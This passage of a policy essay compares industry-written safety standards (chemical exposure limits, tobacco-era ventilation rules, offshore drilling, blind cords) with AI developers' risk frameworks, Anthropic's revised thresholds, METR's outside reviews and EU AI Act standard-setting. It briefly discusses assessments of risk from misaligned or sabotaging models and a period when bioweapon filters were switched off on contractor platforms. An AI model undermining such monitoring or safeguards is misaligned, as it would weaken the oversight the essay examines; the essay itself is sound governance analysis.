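For 28 of the 1976 limits, Roach and Rappaport compared the committee's stated aim with what the researchers it cited had found. In 21 cases, those researchers had already reported harm or irritation below the limit. For example, the committee set a limit of 0.1 ppm for chlorine dioxide to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but a study it cited had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers who breathed less than that.

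The committee's defenders disagreed strongly. Stokinger said no one whose exposure stayed within the limits had been seriously harmed in more than 40 years. The chairman in 1988 said the limits were based on health evidence, though some unusually susceptible workers might not be safe. Yet in 1968, Stokinger had praised limits based on long industrial experience because they were "realistic" and avoided "wasteful over-engineering".

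It is reasonable to consider cost, and the law requires OSHA to consider whether employers can meet a limit. But people took ACGIH's figures for thresholds of safety. Workers who believe that exposure below a limit is safe have no reason to ask for a mask or higher pay, as they could if they knew the limit was a compromise.

In 1989, OSHA again adopted nearly all of ACGIH's limits. NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace safety, had recommended stricter limits for many chemicals. Among 59 chemicals that researchers compared, OSHA's limit was typically two and a half times as high as NIOSH's, and in the worst case a thousand times as high. OSHA left out another 42 chemicals for which NIOSH had a recommendation, solely because ACGIH had no limit for them. A federal appeals court struck down the whole update in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. Many legal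 limits therefore went back to the 1968 figures, and a large number of those are still in force.

ACGIH has become more cautious. For the materials covered in *Assessing the direct occupational and public health impacts of solar radiation management*, its limits are consistently lower than OSHA's. *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide* criticises ACGIH for recommending, without a clear reason, much lower limits than European committees did from nearly the same studies. It seems a private committee can change a lot over 30 years while the law that copied its early work hardly changes.

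### Tobacco smoke and ventilation

The American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE) writes a standard for ventilating buildings, which local building codes often turn into law. The 1981 version required two to five times as much fresh air in places where people smoked. The tobacco company Philip Morris estimated that this would double the cost of heating and cooling those places. The company feared that owners would ban smoking to avoid the expense.

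In 1983, Philip Morris persuaded an organisation of building officials to reject the new standard. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which endorses private standards as national ones, also declined to approve it. ANSI requires consensus, and the tobacco industry and formaldehyde makers had objected.

ASHRAE then formed a new committee under John Janssen of Honeywell, which made ventilation equipment. Tobacco representatives attended its meetings and commented on its drafts, but no health organisation took part. Richard Daynard, a law professor who campaigned against smoking, asked to have a representative at the meetings and received no reply. Janssen later said that anyone could have come. He also said that the tobacco industry was too powerful to oppose and that Daynard's presence would have made consensus impossible.

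The committee's 1989 standard dropped the requirement for extra ventilation where people smoked, except in special lounges. Offices needed 20 cubic feet of outdoor air per person per minute, a rate that was supposed to allow for "a moderate amount of smoking". The committee had aimed to control the smell of smoke, not the diseases it causes. ASHRAE itself had published two papers showing that the proposed rates would not remove the toxins in smoke. According to a 1985 calculation, reducing the risk to a minimal level in an office with smokers would take 5,400 cubic feet per person per minute, 270 times the standard's rate. Janssen wrote in ASHRAE's journal in 1989 that ventilation alone could not effectively control the risk.

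Daynard appealed to ANSI, which at first agreed with him and withheld its approval. It reversed that decision in January 1991 after consulting ASHRAE but not Daynard. The foreword, which is not formally part of the standard, acknowledged that the standard could not prevent every harm from tobacco smoke. Meanwhile, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, was telling employers that smoke was not a problem in well-ventilated buildings.

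The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has estimated that second-hand smoke kills about 41,000 non-smoking adults a year in the United States. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a better ventilation standard would have prevented. Many people breathe smoke at home, where the standard had little influence, and some employers would have allowed smoking whatever ASHRAE wrote.

ASHRAE's ventilation standard could not do what the tobacco industry said it did. *Air pollution in Boston bars before and after a smoking ban* reports ventilation of about 14 litres of air per person per second, close to the 15 that ASHRAE specified. The bars were only 39 per cent full, so the air would have been much worse on a busy night. Even a bar that met the standard could be very smoky, because the required ventilation depended on the number of people, not on how many smoked.

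In 1991, ASHRAE put Gene Tucker of the US Environmental Protection Agency in charge of revising the standard. Tucker's committee had a better balance of interests and began writing a health-based standard. The tobacco industry had at least one representative on the committee and allies on several others. In 1995, Philip Morris planned to fund an engineer's research into how much smoke people found comfortable. It noted that the engineer was an influential ASHRAE member and had a relationship with the company.

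The tobacco industry had decided in advance what it wanted from such research. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* recounts that in 1991 the Tobacco Institute discussed a research plan whose stated objective was to "encourage adoption of a ventilation standard" and discourage a smoking ban. The plan was meant to influence OSHA, which was then considering its own rule on indoor air.

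ASHRAE eventually gave up on a complete revision and changed the standard in pieces, which let the tobacco industry concentrate on the few phrases it cared about. The 1999 version assumed that most buildings would be smoke-free. A year later, ANSI approved removing the words about moderate smoking. Liegl (2000) reported in *ANSI Approves ASHRAE Standard* that ASHRAE made this change after prominent health organisations had identified second-hand smoke as a significant risk. Even in 2002, some within ASHRAE wanted to leave out any reference to health effects as "outside the purpose of the standard" (ACHR News, 2002).

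Most of the engineers who wrote the standard had nothing to gain from cigarettes. They were vulnerable to the tobacco companies' influence because they wanted agreement, and for years almost no one else outside their profession cared enough to attend the meetings.

### Offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010, an oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. President Obama appointed a commission to investigate, and it reported in January 2011.

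The American Petroleum Institute (API) was the oil industry's main lobbying organisation and also wrote many of the industry's technical standards. Engineers from oil companies, drilling contractors and equipment makers did much of the work on its standards committees. The Interior Department, which regulated offshore drilling, had copied dozens of those standards into its own rules.

The commission concluded that API's lobbying compromised it as a source of safety standards. API regularly opposed government rules that would have made drilling safer, because they would also have made it more expensive. People in the industry told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet, rather than best practice. Because the Interior Department relied on API, federal rules had the same weakness.

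No meaningful federal rules covered some of the most important decisions at the well. The cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out, but no regulation specified how to test it. There were also no regulations for the negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. The cement failed, and the crew misread the test a few hours before the explosion.

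The American Petroleum Institute published a recommended practice for managing offshore safety in 1993, and the regulator left it voluntary. In 2009, the regulator proposed making parts of it compulsory, but BP objected that voluntary programmes had been very successful. Seven months later, a well that BP mostly owned blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig.

API said in its defence that it kept its standards work separate from its lobbying and followed ANSI-accredited procedures. Its technical work was good enough to become law. The industry had wanted to keep the 1993 recommended practice optional, but after the disaster the government made it compulsory, more or less as API had written it.

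A stricter standard might not have prevented the blowout. The commission mainly blamed bad management by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, and a careful company would have tested its cement without a rule. But the commission also found that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. European regulators differed from their US counterpart in several ways, so API's role cannot explain the whole gap.

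The government replaced the agency that had regulated drilling and tightened the drilling rules. The commission also wanted the industry to set up a safety institute like the nuclear industry's INPO, and said that API should not run it. The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 and put it inside API.

### Window-blind cords

A small child can silently strangle on a window blind cord within minutes. About nine young children a year have died this way in the United States, according to the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

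Customers are unlikely to force manufacturers to fix this problem, even though the victims are usually the customers' own children and nobody doubts which product was responsible. The risk from any one blind is tiny, many parents have never heard of it, and tenants often live with blinds that a landlord chose. A manufacturer that made safer blinds at a higher price could easily lose sales.

The Window Covering Manufacturers Association published its first safety standard in 1996. It dealt with the loop at the end of the pull cord, but children kept dying on other cords. The industry recalled about 85 million blinds for repair in 2000 and about 50 million more in 2009. It revised the standard repeatedly, relying largely on warning labels and devices that parents had to install properly.

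Manufacturers had known for years how to make blinds without accessible cords. In 2011, consumer groups walked out of talks on a new version of the standard because it would not eliminate the hazard. Around 2015, IKEA and Target decided to stop selling blinds with dangerous cords. The manufacturers' standard did not prohibit those cords until 2018, and then only on ready-made blinds. Customers could still order custom-made blinds with long cords, which manufacturers said some elderly and disabled people needed. At nine deaths a year, about 200 children would have died between the first standard in 1996 and the 2018 version. A strict standard in 1996 would not have saved all of them, because old blinds stay in homes for a long time.

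The law made it difficult for the CPSC to step in. Since 1981, if a voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to comply, the agency has had to rely on it instead of writing its own rule. Consumer groups asked for a mandatory rule in 2013. The CPSC issued one for custom-made blinds in November 2022, and the manufacturers' association sued.

A federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule in September 2023. It found that the CPSC had not let the public see important accident data, had made errors in its cost-benefit analysis, and had set an arbitrary compliance date. The court did not decide that corded blinds were safe. The CPSC itself estimated that the rule's measurable costs were higher than its measurable benefits, so the manufacturers had a serious argument against it. But they would also have had to pay for the change, which weakened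 their claim to be judging the trade-off on everyone's behalf.

The association had meanwhile tightened its own standard, which since June 2024 has also restricted most hanging cords on custom-made blinds. The manufacturers won in court but still gave up much of what they had been defending, probably in part because they expected the government to try again.

### Four ways a standard can go wrong

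Companies' control of the evidence did a lot of harm in the chemical cases. The committee could not set a sound limit for ethylenimine when the people who knew most about it worked for the company that sold it. An AI company that tests its own unreleased model has similar control over what outsiders learn. But publishing all the chemical evidence would have solved only part of the problem. The chlorine dioxide study was public, and the committee cited it while setting a limit that the study did not support.

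Control of votes is easier to see, as when steel companies openly packed the electrical code meeting in 1980. But a majority isn't always necessary. A body that insists on consensus gives a veto to anyone who keeps objecting, and tobacco companies used this to defeat a strict standard in the early 1980s. Daynard also kept objecting, but delayed the lax standard by only a few months. The right to object is much more useful to those who can pay consultants to attend meetings for 20 years.

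Some standards bodies require only what their members already do. This can happen without dishonesty, because a committee that needs everyone's agreement tends to choose a level its weakest member can meet. Outsiders have trouble telling such a standard from one that sensibly accounts for cost, since members describe both as the most that is practical. Vinyl chloride is a rare case in which a regulator tested that claim. The plastics industry had objected to a limit of 50 ppm, but it met a limit of 1 ppm once the law required it.

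Legal deference makes the other three problems worse. ACGIH's limits would have done less damage if they had stayed unofficial guidelines, as the committee intended. Once OSHA adopted the 1968 list, the legal limit for vinyl chloride stayed at 500 ppm for three years after ACGIH had lowered its own to 200. The manufacturers' standard for custom-made window blinds never became law, but its existence helped to prevent a stricter one. Government is responsible for this part of the failure, because it can adopt a private standard and still check the evidence, set an expiry date and keep the power to replace the standard.

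This section includes only standards that failed, so it cannot show how often industry standards fail. Someone looking for four failures would find them whether an industry got 10 or 500 of its 1,000 standards badly wrong. The cases also come from industries that attracted lawsuits and official investigations. Courts forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, and nobody has comparable records for most standards bodies. Some bad standards, and a great many good ones, have probably gone unnoticed as a result.

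Roach and Rappaport found that researchers had reported harm or irritation at exposures below 21 of 28 limits, which is the closest figure here to a failure rate. It covers one committee in one year, and only chemicals for which somebody had studied people exposed below the limit. A fair estimate would need a sample of standards that researchers chose before knowing how they turned out, and a similar sample of government standards, including the chemical limits that OSHA copied and has not changed since.

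## How AI companies and standards committees have set levels so far

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risk in September 2023, and most other leading developers have since written their own. Three years is too short to judge these frameworks by the disasters they prevented or allowed. But companies publish their revisions, so anyone can see which limits each company chose, how it changed them and what reasons it gave.

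### What the company frameworks limit

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared the frameworks that five large developers had in force in autumn 2025. The newer Anthropic entry in the table below comes from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). None of the five documents states an acceptable probability of harm.

| Company | Document | What triggers stronger safeguards or a halt |
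|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Ability to help make known or new chemical and biological weapons; heavy reliance on AI that could commit sabotage; automation of research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | "High" ability for more safeguards, "Critical" ability for a halt to development |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels", such as speeding up AI progress well beyond historical rates |
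| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | "High" ability rules out release, "critical" ability stops development |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted biology and chemistry questions, or being dishonest in half or more of the cases on an honesty test |

OpenAI was still grading models by capability in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations despite grading it "Critical". The company therefore decided both that the model had reached that level and that the safeguards were good enough to release it.

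Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that gave attackers the same help as a competitor's might not meet that description, so Meta's limit can depend on what other companies' models can do. Under its later Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta also considers what a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

xAI's figures look like risk thresholds, but they are test scores. If each restricted question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, somebody who asked 20 of them would get at least one answer 64 per cent of the time. Whether that answer helped to kill anyone would depend on who was asking and what else they had, which the test doesn't measure. The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had not linked its figures to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards.

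Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. It kept a more detailed list of worrying abilities and shared it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Publishing the list might help attackers, but keeping it private prevents the public from seeing where the threshold is.

The Institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.ai, had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish one.

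### Anthropic's promise and its competitors

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". That version already let Anthropic reconsider its safeguards if a less careful competitor passed the same threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general commitment.

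Anthropic's reason was that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without them, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

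The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that passes its threshold for automated AI research, only in certain situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
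| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

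Anthropic has promised least for the situation that would be most dangerous to the public, in which several careless companies are close together. It also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its promises apply only when there is clear or strong evidence, so it is free to continue when it is uncertain.

Anthropic's argument could still be right. Suppose a careless competitor's models carry a 9 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and Anthropic's add another 1 in 1,000. If Anthropic stopped, the total risk would rise only if the competitor's risk grew by more than 1 in 1,000, perhaps because the competitor had been copying Anthropic's safety research. Nobody has measured that effect, and Anthropic makes more money if people believe it is large.

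The policy has some protection against abuse of this argument. If Anthropic thinks the whole industry's risk is high and justifies a model partly by comparison with competitors, it must explain the comparison publicly. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body Anthropic created, must both approve the report that makes the case.

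The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave the rewrite a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't follow. It also welcomed the new regular Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It worried most that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

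The rewrite also removed some of the pressure that such policies were meant to create. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, describes one original aim as creating "forcing functions". If a company had said it couldn't safely train a more capable model without certain protections, its staff would have to hurry to build them. The Roadmap is meant to have a similar effect, but Anthropic calls its contents public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one may embarrass the company without delaying a model.

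### Changes to the safety thresholds

Some of Anthropic's smaller revisions came at convenient times. In May 2025, it first released models with the ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against weapons requests and protection against theft of the model. The same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company did not yet have to meet the standard.

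A year later, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Such AI would let a well-funded team do without one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old threshold.

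The old wording had a problem, since almost any good biology assistant could significantly help somebody, and the change left the existing filters in place. But Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models above this threshold at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. With the new wording, Anthropic could say that its models had not reached the threshold at which it recommends that level of security.

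The same Risk Report revealed that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. Many of the outside vendors that hired the contractors didn't screen people well enough to stop even a fairly unskilled attacker.

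Anthropic later used one of its models to search the exchanges, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from people it had asked to attack the model. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 random transcripts from those deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but took it as a sign that there were probably other problems it had missed.

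Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had overlooked these platforms, raising its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Few companies publish corrections like this. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. Anthropic's August report called the risk from misaligned models "low", but Mowshowitz was inclined to call it "medium".

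### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has another threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress could bring on the other dangers before anyone is ready. A company can reach this threshold without releasing a model. The August report described an internal Anthropic model, "Model 2", that was more capable than the company's best public model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it but was not broadly slowing development.

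Anthropic's models would meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for a large part of the increase. For this second test, the rate must also be double the fastest progress the company saw over an extended period before AI contributed much.

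Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and efficiency together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version doesn't count cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved without AI but stays constant with it, AI has doubled the rate, but the threshold isn't met. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress might stay steady. It admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

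The evaluation group METR (2026) had already criticized the company's evidence on this subject in May, when it reviewed the February report's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that emerged later, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

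The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate of the speedup just under 2, with the true figure more likely lower than higher, but said the company might plausibly have exceeded 2.

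METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. In the ninefold example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

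The public statement was therefore probably true, but it left out how close the company was. Readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2, although they would have prepared very differently for each.

### How Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold

Anthropic announced the change in the filings for its share sale. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true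 because the safety document covers a single model, while the filing concerns the company's direction.

Two days after the last filing, Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. The filing left out which future models the company meant and how much acceleration it expected.

A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold has a reason to decide that it hasn't. Once Anthropic crosses this threshold, its policy calls for comprehensive records of its AI development, ambitious security research and an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. In August, the company described a figure very close to the limit in the way that made it sound safest, as one would expect from a company assessing itself.

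But in November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, even though much of the evidence was a forecast. A company determined to avoid its own rules could have kept collecting data for months. The policy allowed Anthropic to act on expectations, which makes sense because test results show an acceleration only after the research has happened. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. Either may have encouraged Anthropic to be frank, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

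Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". A company can more easily be honest about meeting a threshold when the consequences for it are small, so this episode doesn't show how Anthropic would behave if the same judgement meant withdrawing a profitable model.

### What the outside reviewer could see

Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR to conduct a review. Its policy requires outside review only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. METR began its work in August, before Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Since April, the Trust has also had the power to demand a review, but according to The Next Web, it had not done so by August.

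From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, which was more than METR had expected. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

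Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers go faster, which would harm both safety and its business. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could say where it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers had to trust its judgement about what that evidence meant.

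The terms have varied between reviews. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a criticism before anyone asks. METR also receives free access to models from the companies it assesses, and its work would be much harder without their cooperation.

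These reviews make Anthropic's failures easier to find than those of more secretive companies. Anthropic also had its model Claude check the August report against internal records, and published Claude's criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A company that invited no reviewers and corrected no reports would have a cleaner public record without necessarily being safer.

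### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act makes safety a legal duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply. The Code covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from these models.

Signatories to the Code define their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute summarises the relevant measure as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk. Each signatory must justify its thresholds, explain how they guide its decisions and leave a safety margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail.

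The Code asks for more than most of the 2025 frameworks provided, because their thresholds were mainly verbal descriptions that nobody could measure. It also gives European officials a written justification to challenge. But two companies could submit limits that differed a hundredfold, each with a well-argued justification, and nothing in the Code would settle which was right.

Companies also had special access while the Code was being written. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected in its January 2025 report *Bias baked in* that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Other organisations could send comments, and 430 submissions arrived, but they did not attend these workshops. The Observatory feared that the companies would fill in most of the content.

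The Code's chairs were academics and other experts, including Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, so the companies didn't control the drafting. Bengio and another chair, Nuria Oliver, argued that the Code would make developers mitigate risks they were "uniquely placed to address". That is a good reason to consult developers about safeguards, but a weaker reason to give them separate meetings about a document that already lets them choose their own limits.

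### Harmonised standards and JTC 21

The AI Act treats many ordinary uses of AI as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications or helps run a power grid. A company selling such a system must bring the remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights down to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't say what that level is.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management and human oversight. They gave the work to their joint committee, JTC 21. A company that follows the finished standards can presume that it complies with the law, and for most high-risk systems it checks its own compliance.

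Europe has used harmonised standards for decades to set limits such as how flammable a toy may be. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure whether a toy burns too easily, but a committee cannot settle by measurement how many qualified women a hiring program should be allowed to reject wrongly.

Committees often avoid such questions by describing a process instead of a result. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said this made it harder to enforce an outcome. A standard might require a company to look for bias, record what it finds and take steps to reduce it. The company could comply by doing all of this and still sell a system that discriminates. Because a standard like this doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, each company chooses its own.

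### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 doesn't publish its membership, and its rules forbid participants from revealing who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others named in colleagues' posts or in conference programmes, and found 143 people in total.

| Members the Observatory identified | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
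| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together supplied 78 of the 143 members the Observatory counted, or 55 per cent. This is not a reliable measure of the whole committee, which the Commission says has more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, the share would be 39 per cent if none of the other 57 worked in business and 68 per cent if all of them did. Consultants probably advertise their work on LinkedIn more than trade unionists do, which would make the committee look more commercial than it is. The Observatory counted consultants with industry because they don't have to reveal their clients, but some may work for governments.

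The national committees that decide how each country votes provide better evidence, because a few of them publish their membership lists. Businesses made up 56 per cent of the French AI committee, 50 per cent of the British one and 58 per cent of the Dutch one, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Only 2 of the 89 British members came from civil society.

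The Commission doesn't dispute that industry has a majority. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, which need industry's knowledge, and said civil society had more experts here than in other areas of product safety. The Commission also assesses each standard before giving it legal effect, and member states and the European Parliament can object.

These safeguards are substantial, and an industry majority doesn't always vote the same way. More than half of the corporate members the Observatory found worked for European companies, many in fields such as medical devices and telecoms. Some of those companies buy AI from the large American companies and want it to be safe.

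Large technology companies can still have disproportionate influence, because a company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One anonymous participant described watching people from seven countries raise their hands to make nearly the same point, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but they could help shape it first.

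Civil society groups struggled to keep up. The EU pays some of them to take part, including the European trade union federation, but they have no vote. One nonprofit's expert needed nine months to get access to the documents. An official on a national committee said that about 20 people followed the work closely and at most five did the writing, so having time to write may matter more than having a seat on the committee.

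### Whose risk ISO/IEC 42001 counts

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. According to a participant in both JTC 21 and the international committee, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard was also JTC 21's editor for this item.

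The Commission confirmed to the Observatory that the standard did not fit the Act, partly because ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation. The Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a flaw in it unfairly rejects 1,000 people a year, who lose $3,000 each in pay. Fixing the flaw would cost $500,000, but the company expects to pay only $100,000 in complaints and fines if it does nothing. A competent risk manager would leave the flaw alone if "risk" means risk to the company, but would fix it if "risk" means risk to the applicants, because the fix would prevent $3 million in lost pay each year.

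The organisational definition works for its original purpose of helping a company manage threats to itself. But in a law meant to protect other people, it would leave out the externality that made the law necessary. A company could follow the standard fully and still choose the level of risk that suited its own finances.

According to the same participant, nobody had challenged the definition in the international committee until it came up in Europe as a possible part of the law. JTC 21 then agreed to go through the text line by line and change whatever didn't match the Act. The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some participants suspected that large companies wanted the delay because they preferred to keep the work at the international level, but Corporate Europe Observatory offers no direct evidence of this.

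The committee missed the Commission's 2025 target for finishing the standards. In October 2025, its draft on quality management became the first of the AI Act standards to go out for public comment. The following month, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. Late standards can therefore delay the legal protection the Act gives the public.

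### Are these levels looser than the public would choose?

AI companies have not stated what level of risk they accept, so nobody can directly compare it with the limits used elsewhere. If Anthropic had said that it accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 100 people, anyone could compare that with the 1 in 100,000 that British nuclear inspectors use for accidents of that size, but "low" gives no number to compare. It is also unclear what level the public would choose if told about the benefits as well as the dangers.

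Anthropic's policy is the most useful evidence because it sets out the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that, once AI greatly accelerates research, a developer make a strong case that neither attackers backed by powerful states nor insiders, including its chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security projects, record and analyse its AI development, test its models and safeguards, and report on the results. It could do all of this well and still fall short of its recommendation. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations on its own.

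That gap became more important in November, when Anthropic decided it had met this threshold. The company has in effect said it may accept more risk than it thinks the industry should. It blames competition, and the earlier calculation also predicted that a firm that fears its rivals will accept more risk than one bound by a common rule. This is fairly strong evidence that competition makes the levels looser, but it doesn't prove that the public would choose the levels Anthropic recommends for the industry.

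The revisions are weaker evidence. Several gave Anthropic more freedom, and at least two came when the old wording had become inconvenient. But others made it more accountable, for example by letting the Trust demand outside reviews. A company will also learn from experience that some of its early rules were badly written, and correcting them can look much like weakening them.

In Europe, the record so far mostly shows who had influence. An industry majority is a reason to examine the standards closely but not evidence of what they will contain. On ISO/IEC 42001, the large technology companies did not get what they wanted, although they had more people and had written the first draft. The companies' opponents could cite the AI Act, which had already specified whose risks counted.

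## What reduces the conflict of interest

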